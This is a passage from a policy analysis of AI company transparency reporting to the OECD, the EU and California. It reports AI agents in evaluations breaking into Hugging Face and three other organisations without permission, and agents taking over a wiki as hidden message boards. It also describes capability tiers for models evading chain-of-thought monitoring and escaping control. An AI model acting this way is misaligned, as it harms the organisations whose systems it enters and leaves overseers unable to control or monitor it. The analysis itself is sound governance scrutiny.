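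The state laws almost certainly apply to both companies too, given the size of their models and their revenue. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta and xAI, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published or updated fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Meta and xAI had already published earlier versions without any legal duty, but the laws gave them a reason to improve those versions. The OECD's questionnaire could not do the same, because neither company ever answered it.

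The institute also found that the five companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear account of who decides, so a duty to publish a framework evidently does not guarantee that it will be precise. The OECD reports have the same three gaps.

### OpenAI's document for California and Brussels

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the clearest example of a document written to meet legal requirements. (Microsoft's frontier safety framework has the same name.) OpenAI describes it as the framework that California requires and as the public summary of the framework it prepared under the EU code. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework as its own policy, which may go beyond current law. Anthropic similarly has a compliance framework for SB 53 and other rules, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

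OpenAI was far more exact in this document than in its first report to the OECD.

| Subject | Report to the OECD, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm counts as severe | No figure | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident |
| Levels of capability | Names High and Critical but does not define them | Describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, with examples |
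| Protection of model weights | Access by role, cryptography, monitoring and secured environments | Encryption in storage and in transit, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs |
| Who is responsible | A group of senior leaders and a board committee | Also names OpenAI OpCo LLC for California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU |
| Changes to the policy | OpenAI "regularly iterates" on its policies | A review at least every 12 months; material changes published with reasons within 30 days |

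Some of this follows the law almost word for word. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from SB 53, and so does the 30-day deadline for publishing changes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had set a much higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths.

The tiers for loss of control are the most interesting addition. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade many kinds of test, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). At the third tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is escaping human control. A year earlier, OpenAI had no thresholds for a model that resists shutdown. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories of the EU code have to assess, which probably explains why OpenAI now has tiers for it. But OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and it has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation,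 another of the four risks.

OpenAI also explains that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If it accepts the risk, it records why, and under what conditions that reasoning might stop being valid. This explanation would have been a much better answer than the one OpenAI gave when the OECD asked in 2025 how test results lead to action.

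OpenAI's disclosures still have gaps. The company says it "may" consult outside experts, so readers cannot tell when it has to. It does not publish a test score that would stop a release, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment.

The law is probably not the only reason for the improvement. OpenAI had already defined its High and Critical levels in April 2025, when no law required it to, and 13 months of progress in AI had given it more to explain. OpenAI lists two risk management standards, frontier safety laws and an earlier proposal by METR among the influences on its new framework. It does not mention the G7's code or the OECD's questionnaire.

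### What an independent index finds

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is a useful check because its researchers decide whether information is public. In the December 2025 edition, they scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024, but the researchers had revised the indicators, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

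| Company | Stanford score, December 2025 | EU code of practice | Reports to the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 39 | Signed | 2025 |
| Anthropic | 46 | Signed | 2025 and 2026 |
| Google | 41 | Signed | 2025 and almost certainly 2026 |
| Meta | 31 | Refused | None |
| Microsoft | Not scored | Signed | 2025 and 2026 |
| OpenAI | 35 | Signed | 2025 and 2026 |
| xAI | 14 | Safety and security chapter only | None |

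The four scored companies that reported to the OECD all scored higher than Meta and xAI, but this is weak evidence that the questionnaire makes companies more open, because companies inclined to disclose may be more willing to answer it. Meta is only four points behind OpenAI, and IBM, which has never reported to the OECD, came first in the index with 95 points.

Anthropic scored highest of the six on the index, although it had written almost nothing in the OECD's form. OpenAI scored 11 points lower after answering nearly every question on the form in its own words. Someone who judged the two by their OECD reports alone would probably have ranked OpenAI higher.

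A company can answer a question about its training data without disclosing much. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini says the data comes from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's researchers did not consider this enough, and their *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. OpenAI's answer to the OECD was equally general. The EU now requires a public summary of training data, so the law again requires more than the questionnaire does.

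### What the companies said about incidents

Incidents are a good test of all these arrangements, because an outsider most needs to hear from a company when something has gone wrong. In 2025 the five American frontier developers answered questions 4e and 4f, on sharing information about incidents and reporting them publicly, as follows:

- **Amazon.** Amazon says that it shares information through "reporting and notification mechanisms" and with others in the industry, and that it balances transparency against security. For anything further it refers readers to other documents, including its frontier safety framework. It never says whether it reports incidents publicly.
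- **Anthropic.** Anthropic refers to its Transparency Hub in both answers and adds only that it has signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement on sharing information. It does not answer the question about public reporting in the form.
- **Google.** Google also cites the forum's agreement. It says that it has reported incidents publicly, and mentions an example on its company blog and the page where its cloud business lists service problems.
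- **Microsoft.** Microsoft discloses incidents to government agencies "when required" and shares common threats with other model providers when it thinks this appropriate. It gives by far the fullest example, a lawsuit against a network that used stolen customer credentials to break into AI services and resell access to them.
- **OpenAI.** OpenAI says that it tells partners and customers directly, makes legal disclosures where required, and "occasionally" publishes a blog post. It reserves public disclosure for incidents with a broader impact, such as safety concerns.

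Microsoft's example is the best of these because a reader can follow it from start to finish. A court in Virginia unsealed the complaint in January 2025, and in February Microsoft named four of the main developers of the tools. Microsoft cut off the network's access and seized a website. It also says it has publicised new ways of attacking AI models, and that it privately warns other companies about flaws in their products.

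None of the five companies says which kinds of incident it will always make public, or how quickly. The agreement that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft cite covers sharing information among competitors, which may well make models safer but does not inform the public.

The answers are also mostly about people attacking or misusing AI. In its answer to 4d, on internal records, Microsoft says that every incident in 2024 involved someone trying to misuse its products or get around its security, and that none resulted from a malfunction of an AI system or arose during harmless use. That claim is unusually specific for an OECD report, and if true, it helps explain why companies wrote so little about models that cause trouble by themselves.

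### How the incidents of 2026 became public

In 2026 the trouble came from the models. Three episodes involved AI agents from OpenAI or Anthropic that used other organisations' systems without permission:

- **Hugging Face.** Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, says that OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers.
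- **Three organisations.** On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured evaluations, the earliest of them in April, according to Anadolu Agency.
- **The German wiki.** OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a software developers' site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective pieced the episode together from the site's edit history and published it on 4 September, as told in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

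The public learned of the first episode from the victim, the second from the developer, and the third from outside researchers and journalists. OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode on 5 September, the day after the researchers' report, and said its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), the confirmation followed Reuters' own report that the agents had taken over the site earlier in the year. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites Reuters as reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks without telling the public.

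Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had told the OECD that it publishes posts about incidents with a broader impact, "such as major system updates or safety concerns". It also wrote "when appropriate", so it would be hard to prove that OpenAI broke its word, and the answer was too vague to give anyone grounds for a complaint to the OECD.

Searches did not find the text of the second-round reports, so it is unknown whether they mention any of this. Going by the OECD's list, Anthropic probably submitted its report in June, at least a month before it disclosed the three breaches. It is unclear whether Anthropic knew of them by then, so leaving them out would not by itself be evidence of concealment. OpenAI's report dates from the third quarter. Unless OpenAI submitted it in the first three weeks of July, it already knew about the Hugging Face incident, and it may have known about the wiki too.

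Even so, it could have completed the form without mentioning either, because the OECD does not ask in version 2.0 what went wrong in the past year. The reports also came out only in October, weeks after the press had covered all three episodes.

Legal reporting requirements fit these cases badly. In California, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly makes catastrophe more likely. It is at best arguable that any of the three episodes qualifies. Signatories of the EU code have deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face probably comes close to being a security breach, but The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category.

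Both systems also send reports to officials. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. A developer could therefore report an incident promptly and correctly without the public hearing about it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a similar procedure, in which staff check whether the law requires a report and whether any other outreach is advisable, "including under any voluntary commitments", and send what is required to the authorities. OpenAI does not promise in the framework to tell the public.

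The July attack also gives reason for caution about trusting written controls, including those in legal documents. In May, OpenAI published a statement that it runs its models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing access by default. Two months later, some of its agents, which METR's investigation describes as supposedly isolated, were inside another company's systems. The statement may have been a fair description of OpenAI's normal practice, but readers could not tell from it how well the isolation worked.

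After the wiki episode, OpenAI said it would publish, within weeks, a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. The OECD could do something similar for all companies by adding one required question: which incidents in the past year involved a model acting outside its permitted limits, and where can readers find an account of each? Companies would not have to reveal security details, and a false "none" would be easy to expose later. An annual form is far too slow to serve as a warning, but it could keep a complete public record in one place, which none of the laws currently does.

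### Whether one common report saves work

The OECD responds to the charge of duplication mainly by arguing that a shared report makes many sets of rules more consistent. IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) reports that the OECD aligned version 2.0 with several risk management systems to promote consistency worldwide. Business at OECD, which represents companies there, also sees the framework as a promising way to set common expectations about transparency, but adds that each organisation should decide for itself what to report.

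Salesforce makes the case most forcefully. In a July 2026 guest article for the OECD, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce's chief ethics officer, Paula Goldman, calls fragmentation "the real threat". She argues that countries define risk and transparency differently, which makes compliance harder for companies just as AI agents make it harder to say who is accountable. Salesforce helped to develop version 2.0 and sells AI agents to businesses in many countries, so it would benefit from more uniform rules. But a customer choosing between suppliers from Japan, France and the United States also has good reason to want them all to answer the same questions.

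The French AI safety centre CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the EU's rules in June 2026. In *Bridging frameworks*, another OECD guest article, Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report that 80 percent of the OECD's questions concern matters that the EU rules cover, and that 58 percent of those align strongly or partially. So about 46 percent of all the questions match the EU rules at least partially.

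Ségerie and Salter welcome the overlap because a company can reuse the evidence it has prepared for the EU when it reports to the OECD. This probably saves time, but it also means that the company does the hard work for the EU and then copies some of it into the OECD's form. The public benefits from the part the company copies, since the EU's regulators keep most of the rest private.

A more sceptical reader would conclude that binding rules account for nearly all the changes companies make. The companies' own reports give this some support. Microsoft told the OECD that it prepared for new regulation, including the EU's AI Act, by training staff and by writing new policies in 2024 for developing and releasing models. OpenAI listed EU guidelines among the standards that shape its governance. Neither company said that it had changed a policy because of the G7's code.

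However, Microsoft says in the same answer that its frontier safety framework, one of those new policies, originated in the voluntary commitments made in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023. California then made a practice that the leading companies had already adopted a legal duty for all large developers. Voluntary commitments did much to shape the content of these policies, and the law has since made the policies harder to abandon. The OECD's questionnaire arrived between the commitments and the law and seems to have had little influence on either.

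The claim about saving work is weakest for frontier developers. OpenAI still has to satisfy California, New York and the EU separately, and the questionnaire adds another form. This would change only if a government agreed to accept an OECD report in place of one it requires. California's law allows the state to accept compliance with suitable federal rules on incidents in place of its own, but it has no such provision for OECD reports.

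The questionnaire is more useful for topics and companies that the laws don't cover. It includes staff training, the labelling of AI-generated content and safety research, which SB 53 largely omits. It also reaches companies such as Salesforce and KDDI, which buyers may want to compare with OpenAI or Google but which do not train models on the scale that California regulates. The documents that frontier developers write for California are now a better source on how they handle the most severe risks.
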